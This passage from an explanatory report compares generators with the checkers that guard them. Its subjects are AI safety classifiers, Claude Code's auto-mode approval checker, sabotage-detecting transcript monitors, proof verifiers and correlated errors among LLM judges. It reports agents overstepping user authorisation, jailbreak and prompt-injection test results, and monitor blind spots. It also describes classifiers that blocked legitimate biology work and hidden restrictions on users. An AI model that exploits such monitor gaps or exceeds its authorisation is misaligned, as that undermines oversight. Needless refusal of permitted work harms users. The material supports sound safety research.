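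| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Serious bypasses found by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

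A serious bypass is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems against each other. Together, they had eight serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate. However, the systems guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the test questions and rewards between rounds. Nobody in the paid testing found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. Experts outside that programme found one against the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

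The bypass figures are not miss rates, because many of the attempts would have failed anyway. The closest figure to a miss rate comes from about 7,000 stored exchanges in which testers tried to extract weapons information. With the probe as the only checker, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. If each attack had that chance of success, independently of the others, someone who tried a hundred different attacks would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can also revise a failed attack, which a test on stored exchanges doesn't measure.

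The probe reads the generator's internal state, so it is hardly separate from the generator. Yet its scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone.

### Harmless requests refused

The newest system refuses about one in 2,000 real requests. Some of those refusals are correct, so the false-alarm rate is probably a little lower. But few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, and false alarms are much more common when the forbidden subject is close to common topics.

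When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards also covered cybersecurity and biology more broadly. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

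According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions such as how to interpret a lab result. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic says that the new version still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

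A classifier can also become stricter. After Amazon researchers found that rewording their requests got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. This is the closest of these designs to Simplex, since a weaker system takes over from a stronger one. But nobody has verified the weaker model the way engineers verify a backup flight controller. Anthropic considers the weaker model safer because it can't give an attacker as much help.

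False alarms also affect people other than the user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the classifiers refused some of their test questions or sent them to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) covered a complaint about Anthropic restricting Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models without telling users when it was doing so. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that false alarms might increase as it refined the classifiers. Hidden checks make the false-alarm rate harder to measure because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

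### Approving an agent's actions

The checker in Claude Code's auto mode, which compares an agent's actions with written rules and the user's messages, doesn't check every action. Anthropic lets the agent read files without a check because reading changes nothing, and edit files inside the project without one because the user can review and undo the edits. The checker examines shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker has to judge what the script would do.

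It also checks work that one agent passes to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as a user message, so anything the first agent invents would look authorised. The checker therefore examines the instructions before the handover, and the second agent's actions before its results come back.

Anthropic varied how much of the session the checker saw. When the checker also saw the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, it did worse on real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

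The miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode varies widely between tests. The highest rate comes from an outside stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Opus then judged which of the agent's 253 actions went too far, and humans verified its judgments.

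| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the checker | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
| Outside stress test, 142 actions that went too far | 81% |

The stress test gives a much worse result partly because it counts actions that the checker never sees. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far (81%), and the published rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the checker. The checker missed 64 of the 91 excessive actions that did reach it (70%). It also wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it examined (32%), compared with 0.4% on the real traffic of Anthropic's employees. The scenarios concentrated on actions that exceeded what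 the user had authorised, where the checker is weakest, and the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, now an old model. For these reasons, the 81% miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, as is the 6% miss rate on attempts to leak data, because those are easier to recognise.

The checker catches far more dangerous commands than a bored human does. In the study where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode let through. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and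 may have used manual approval for different work.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack the agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no checker, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to such attacks. The tests offer better evidence about OpenAI's checker. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access to the computer and 5.8% when a reviewer checked its actions.

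The checker uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text that models process, for each action it examines. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for these tokens in August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Reading an agent's whole record

Some harmful behaviour shows up only over many actions, so developers also have AI models read the full record of an agent's work. The large AI laboratories use these reviewers on their own internal agents. Unlike a person, a model doesn't get bored, and auto mode's block rate stayed level however long the session lasted. But auto mode's checker reads only part of the record, and it performed worse when Anthropic gave it more of the record.

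In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov and colleagues (2025) gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then asked other models to identify the sabotage from records of what the agents did. The best reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random record of sabotage as more suspicious than a random clean one about 87% of the time. Abbasi and colleagues' detector of hijacked agents ranked sessions about as well, yet most of its alarms were false when attacks were rare.

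Finding the exact mistake is harder. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the records of teams of agents that had failed at a task. The best method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step where the mistake happened was right 14.2% of the time. Both studies used models that are well over a year old, and current ones may do much better.

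### Checking a proof, and checking the checker

A verifier judges whether a proposed answer is correct. Verifiers are easy to build for problems with a known numerical answer, but a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a proof has no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check written proofs without a reference solution. It follows a marking guide that gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

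Mathematicians marked a sample of proofs, and the researchers rewarded the verifier for matching their marks. If the expert's mark is s and the verifier's is v, then

reward = 1 − |v − s|

A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct mark of 0, even if every fault it described was imaginary. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks remained as accurate. However, the verifier was trained to raise that score, so some of the gain may not reflect better criticism.

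The next step was to train a generator to write proofs that the verifier would mark highly. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment too. Let s now be the verifier's mark for the proof, g the generator's own mark, and m the quality of the generator's self-criticism. Leaving out a requirement about format,

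reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |g − s|) × m

Suppose the self-criticism is otherwise perfect, so m is 1. A generator that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless. A generator that writes a correct proof gets 0.76 if it wrongly dismisses the proof and 1 if it recognises that the proof is correct. The generator does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it answers.

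The generator and verifier began as separate models, but in the final tests a single model wrote the proofs and checked them. For each of the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then rewrote the best proofs using the criticisms from those checks, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 of its checks.

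Repeating a check helps only if the checker has some chance of detecting the flaw. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, a proof containing it would pass all 64 analyses about once in 850 times. If the model could not detect the flaw at all, the proof would pass every time.

Human experts marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified real faults in the others. These results are encouraging, but calculating the miss rate would require counting how many flawed proofs passed.

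### Proofs that a small program can check

Lean is a programming language that lets mathematicians write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it addresses a bottleneck in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is small. Users can also export a proof and have it checked independently, which protects against a bug in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The kernel checks each proof against the rules of logic, a few standard axioms and the exact statement the proof is meant to establish. It shares nothing with the AI model that wrote the proof, and a persuasive but wrong argument has no effect on it. As in Simplex, people can inspect the checker much more thoroughly than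 the system it checks.

Axiom, a math startup, pairs its AI system with a separate checker, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language. The system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and the checker verifies every step. The system has sometimes solved an open research problem by itself in about 24 hours.

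Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it rejects any proof with a gap, even one that a mathematician could easily fill, so a rejection is no evidence that the theorem is false. The main drawback is the work of writing the proof in enough detail, which AI has greatly reduced.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, can be written formally as "for every number n, there are primes p and p + 2 that are both larger than n". If the translator leaves out "larger than n", the primes 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every n. Lean would accept the two-line proof, which is valid but does not show that there are infinitely many such pairs.

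noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes this point about ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. A person still has to read the translation, and a mistake there produces no error message, only a true theorem about something else. Lean also has shortcuts that a reader should look for. The command "sorry" tells Lean to accept a step without proof, and another command, "native_decide", makes the result depend on a much larger body of software than the kernel. The main files for OpenAI's ten proofs used neither.

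On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of the proof checker Lean, reported that about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check. The other 400 or so depended on human readers or other AI models to find mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Lean would reject a proof if a wrong sign made a step invalid. But if the wrong sign were in the statement being proved, and the altered statement were true, Lean could accept a correct proof of it.

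Formal checking works for mathematics and for software with a precise specification. Nobody knows how to write a formal statement of "this action will not harm the user" that covers the cases people care about.

### A checker with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, thinks today's language models are unsuitable as checkers. They learn to imitate people and then to win people's approval, and he argues that both kinds of training can give them hidden goals and a reason to deceive. He proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would only make predictions. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build it.

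*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design, which begins by relabelling the training text so that an article claiming X is recorded as the fact that someone claimed X. Only things like measurements, proofs and computed results count as direct facts. To explain why someone made a claim, the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. For example, if many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief.

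The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. They want the predictor to favor no outcome over another, just as a weather model doesn't favor sunshine over rain. The predictor also contains a generator, which proposes possible explanations, and a checker, which estimates how likely they are. LawZero describes this arrangement as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator".

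As a guard, the predictor would estimate the probability of a particular harm if an agent takes an action, p₁, and if it does not, p₀. The system would block the action when

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If an action would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block it. An action that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in 100 million would also score 2.3, so a sensible threshold depends on how likely and how serious the harm is to begin with. A block can trigger a safe fallback, as in Simplex, but somebody still has to design one for each use.

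The argument for safety concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would hide serious risks from the people relying on it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

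They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which random errors would hardly ever produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm. But nobody has measured either, and the proof gives little reassurance unless both are small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the researchers have proposed experiments to test them.

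One objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable, for example by issuing self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the outcomes of its predictions never feed back into the training run that produced it, or into the choice between versions of it. Another objection is that the predictor might contain information about a danger that it doesn't report. The design makes it express its reasoning in ordinary statements whose probabilities affect the final answer, so a false explanation should reduce its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the predictor might contain information that it can't put into words.

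A more practical problem is that the argument covers deception by the checker but not honest mistakes. An honest predictor could still miss a danger that its data did not reveal. Bengio and colleagues also exclude hostile prompts from their proof. Yet mistakes and attacks caused the published failures of guard classifiers and of auto mode, and Scientist AI might suffer from both. The paper also specifies what the relabelling step must achieve but gives no complete method for doing it.

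In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said the same predictor could later become an agent if people asked it which actions would safely achieve a goal. One model would then be both agent and guard, which he thinks would remove any incentive for the agent to trick its guard. But the guard would also make the same errors about the world as the agent.

Wiblin's summary mentions critics who expect the approach to be less sound in practice than in theory and think it may arrive too late because the leading companies are moving so fast. Bengio accepts that it might not be ready in time, but says the stakes are high enough to justify trying several approaches. LawZero is both training small models from scratch, to compare them with ordinary models of the same size, and adapting existing models, which is faster but loses the mathematical guarantees.

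In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to Scientist AI. By November, LawZero had published the theory and some related experiments on language models but had not yet shown a working product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate the first working products in 2027, so Scientist AI does not yet have a miss rate or false-alarm rate to compare with those of checkers already in use.

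## Do a generator and its checker fail on the same cases?

A checker helps most on the cases the generator gets wrong. If the two fail on the same cases more often than chance predicts (*correlated failure*), the checker can be highly accurate overall and still miss most of the generator's errors. The same problem weakens a series of checkers or a group of programs that vote on an answer.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

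John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine or a brain could work reliably when its parts do not. He assumed that every part gives a wrong output with the same small probability, ε, whatever the other parts are doing. Without correction, these errors build up until a memory circuit that has to renew its contents at every step is as likely to be wrong as right.

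His remedy was to run three copies of the machine on the same input and take the majority output. This goes wrong if at least two copies are wrong, or if the part that counts the votes makes a mistake of its own. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, then

error after the vote = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that two or more copies are wrong. If each copy errs 10% of the time and the voting part errs 1% of the time, one vote cuts the error rate to about 3.7%. Voting among three copies of that whole arrangement cuts it to 1.4%. Further rounds bring it down to just over 1%, but never below the error rate of the voting part. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, called this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation.

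Voting works only if the parts are fairly reliable. If each part's error rate, ε, is one-sixth or more, repeated voting pushes the chance of a wrong output towards one-half. Von Neumann's first design, which he could prove would work with any circuit, had a much stricter limit of 0.73%. It was also impractically large, because the number of parts roughly triples with every step of the calculation. His second design carries each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines and needs far fewer parts. According to Shannon, using 60,000 parts in place of one could reduce an error rate of 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10²⁰.

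All these gains require the parts to fail independently. Without that assumption, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error after a vote would be no more than ε + 3η, a limit higher than the error without a vote. He described an assumption that allowed parts to affect each other's failures as "a good deal more realistic", but used the simpler assumption of independence. His second design also shuffles the lines between stages, because a fault that kept returning to the same part could persist.

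### What correlation costs

If two components each fail with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is r, then

chance that both fail = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the components always fail together. For two components that each fail 5% of the time:

| Correlation, r | Both fail | Share of one component's failures that the other repeats |
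|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes a double failure about ten times as common as it would be if the failures were independent. The last column matters most for a checker. On randomly chosen cases, the checker would be right 95% of the time, but it would fail on more than half of the cases that the generator gets wrong.

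Correlation increases double failures by an even larger factor when the components are very reliable. If two components each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000.

Two checkers can have correlated failures even if they share nothing, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and each checker fails on 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each fails on 32%. Each checker then fails on 5% of cases overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on about 1.1% of cases, roughly four times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent overall. In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee made a general argument of this kind about computer programs. Workload can also link failures, as when a cell loses proofreading and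 the extra errors overwhelm mismatch repair.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers adopted a form of voting called N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used pairs for signalling. The case for the method depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

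Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more.

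Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

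Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and some of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a casual programming process and inadequate testing, and said that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiment had counted matching faults in the code and never tested independence. A vote fails when several programs fail on the same input, even if their faults are quite different. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that reached the same conclusion as theirs. One of the critics was in the group that carried it out. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports it.

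Voting still cut failures about 17-fold in the experiment. By the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on 70 inputs in 100,000, and groups of three programs failed on about 4. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million, so the calculation that engineers relied on underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

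Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming two programs fail independently when a system needs the very high reliability required of the most critical software. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, someone would have to run them billions of times.

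*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI-written programs. It used the same specification, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs had the same fault. They should have calculated the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Using a different company's coding agent gave little protection, since more than half of the pairs of programs from different agents that could be compared failed on exactly the same inputs.

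Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting one very bad program. That program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. Ron and colleagues nevertheless present the reduction as strong evidence for the method.

In a larger study covering more kinds of task, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, voting gave less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. Mixing models therefore helped, and mattered much more than changing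 the programming language or the wording of the request.

### Bacteria with several safeguards

*Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* (Gallagher, Patel and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar test on living cells. The researchers engineered *E. coli* to grow only when supplied with certain synthetic chemicals. One safeguard was a repressor, a protein that keeps an essential gene switched off unless the right chemical is present. Another was an enzyme that cuts up the cell's DNA when the researchers switch on the enzyme's gene. They then counted the cells that escaped, meaning those that grew where they should have died.

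| Safeguards | Share of cells that escaped |
|---|---|
| One controlled gene | about 1 in a million |
| Two controlled genes, same repressor | about 1 in a million |
| One controlled gene, with extra copies of the repressor gene | 1 in 22 million |
| DNA-cutting enzyme | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Controlled gene, extra repressors and DNA-cutting enzyme | 1 in 1.8 billion |

Adding a second controlled gene made no difference because both genes depended on the same repressor. A single mutation that disabled the repressor switched both on permanently. Extra copies of the repressor gene helped because a mutation in one copy left the others working.

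The last row combines the two safeguards above it. If they failed independently, about one cell in 23 trillion would escape, but the measured rate is roughly 13,000 times higher. That measured rate is close to the lowest the test could detect, so the exact figure is unreliable. But at the predicted rate, a test of that size would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding even one escaped cell.

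Gallagher and colleagues also built a strain in which two controlled genes had different repressors. No cells escaped in the standard test, but some did after three days in a litre of liquid that started with about a billion cells. The researchers suggest that some cells survived without growing, which gave the safeguards time to fail one after another. Some escaped cells also had a mutation in the gene for the mismatch repair protein MutS. If the mutation disabled the protein, it would have raised the mutation rate across the whole genome and made every safeguard more likely to fail. In a strain with four layers of safeguards, including the DNA-cutting enzyme, none of the 790 billion cells escaped in two weeks.

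### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which gives them a reason to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and the most accurate models shared the most errors.

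Research from 2026 shows what this does to groups of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of r,

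number of independent judges they are worth = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation, r, could not raise that figure above 2.6, because its limit is 1/r.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model was right more often than the vote. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time, so complete agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

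Other studies found much the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98% of the questions, but a vote misses the right answer when most models agree on a wrong one.

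Some of these apparent shared errors may come from faulty marking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. The study could not establish whether the cause was similar training, unwritten rules, or disagreement among the people whose marks it used as the reference. The same doubt applies to Kohli's results, since people can disagree about what a sentence means.

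Choosing a checker from another company does not reliably prevent shared errors. Mixing models helped in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors were more closely related within model families than across them on one set of questions, and slightly less so on another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. A second stage helped most when its errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced, and this difference came from pairing a model that tended to avoid a definite verdict with one that tended to give one. The study compared only six arrangements of fairly small models, so the pattern is tentative.

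### Judges that favour their own kind

Earlier research found that language models tend to rate their own writing highly, so evaluators often use a different model as the judge, but this may not be enough. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the similarity of two models by how often both made the same mistakes, after adjusting for each model's accuracy.

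All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Favouritism may be the wrong word for this, because a judge without the correct answers has to rely on what it would have answered itself. It will accept an error it would also have made, and it may reject a better model's correct answer if its own would have been different. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, judges gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from the same company, and gave stronger models too little.

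Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that errors became more similar as the models improved. Better models make fewer errors, so a strong generator and checker may still be safer than a weak pair. But the errors that remain are harder for another model to catch.

### Can a model correct itself?

When a model checks its own answer, the generator and the checker are the same system. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school maths problems, without telling it which ones were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Some earlier researchers had reported success with self-review, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

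Models sometimes fail to correct their own errors even when they have the knowledge to do so. In 2025, Ken Tsui showed 14 models the same errors either in a user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own earlier output. The models failed to correct about 64% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prevented most of these failures. The models had no special training in long reasoning, so they may have seen few examples of a writer stopping to admit a mistake.

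Training can improve self-correction considerably, as it did for DeepSeekMath-V2 when researchers rewarded the model for assessing its own work honestly. But those rewards depended on a verifier trained on human experts' marks, so the outside feedback came during training instead of at the time of checking. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in subjects where nobody can supply reliable marks.

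### Can a model report what is going on inside it?

A model might check itself better if it could observe its own workings. In March 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave a plausible but inaccurate explanation, describing the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

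In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published more direct tests in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the most effective settings, so as a checker of its own internal state it had a miss rate of about 80%. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

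In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own. It sometimes invented a reason for choosing it, like the people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. This suggests that the model was checking the word against some record of what it had intended, much as the brain compares an action with a copy of the motor command, and that adding the pattern altered that record.

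These tests change a model's activity in ways that would not occur in normal use, and newer models may do better. But the tests show that a model's account of itself can be accurate on one occasion and invented on another, and that a reader can't tell which from the account alone.

### How a closely related checker can still help

A checker that shares the generator's origin can still be useful, because correlated failures reduce its value without eliminating it. In the earlier example, where each component fails 5% of the time, both fail on only 2.6% of cases even when the correlation is 0.5.

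Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number can take a huge amount of computing, but a model that could never find them could still check a proposed pair almost perfectly by multiplying them. This advantage disappears when the checker has to know the answer to recognise it. A model that has the wrong date for a battle is no better at checking the date than at supplying it.

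A checker closely related to the generator can also use different evidence. In Fleming and Daw's model, a rater with separate evidence can catch errors that it would always miss if it had only the actor's evidence. A language model can get separate evidence by running a program it has written, looking up a source, or working through a problem again without access to its first attempt. Claude Code's auto mode gets a similar benefit by withholding information from its checker. The checker came from the same model family as the agent but never received the agent's justifications, and it did worse on real cases of overstepping when Anthropic included them.

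New evidence is less useful if the generator and the checker make the same mistake about the task. Suppose a model writes a program that finds the circle passing through three points when the task is to find the smallest circle containing them, as many models did in Ron and colleagues' experiment. If the model also writes the tests, it may work out the expected answers with the same wrong circle, and the program would then pass every test.

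## What happens when the checked system adapts to its checker?

A generator and a checker that start with unrelated weaknesses can end up failing on the same cases if the generator changes in response to the checker. Viruses and tumour cells that survive an immune attack multiply, and AI training reinforces whatever answers score well, so whatever the check misses becomes more common. This doesn't happen in DNA proofreading, because a wrong letter that the exonuclease misses doesn't make the polymerase more likely to make that kind of error again.

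Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and each immune attack kills 99.9% of the cells it can recognise. One cell in a million has a mutation that stops the immune system from recognising it.

| Attack | Visible cells left | Invisible cells left | Share of cells the attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Second | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Third | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Fourth | 0 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

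If the miss rate had stayed at 0.1%, the chance of even one cell surviving all four attacks would have been about one in a thousand. Instead, a thousand invisible cells remain, and they can grow into a new tumour that the same attack cannot kill.

### How the immune system shapes tumours

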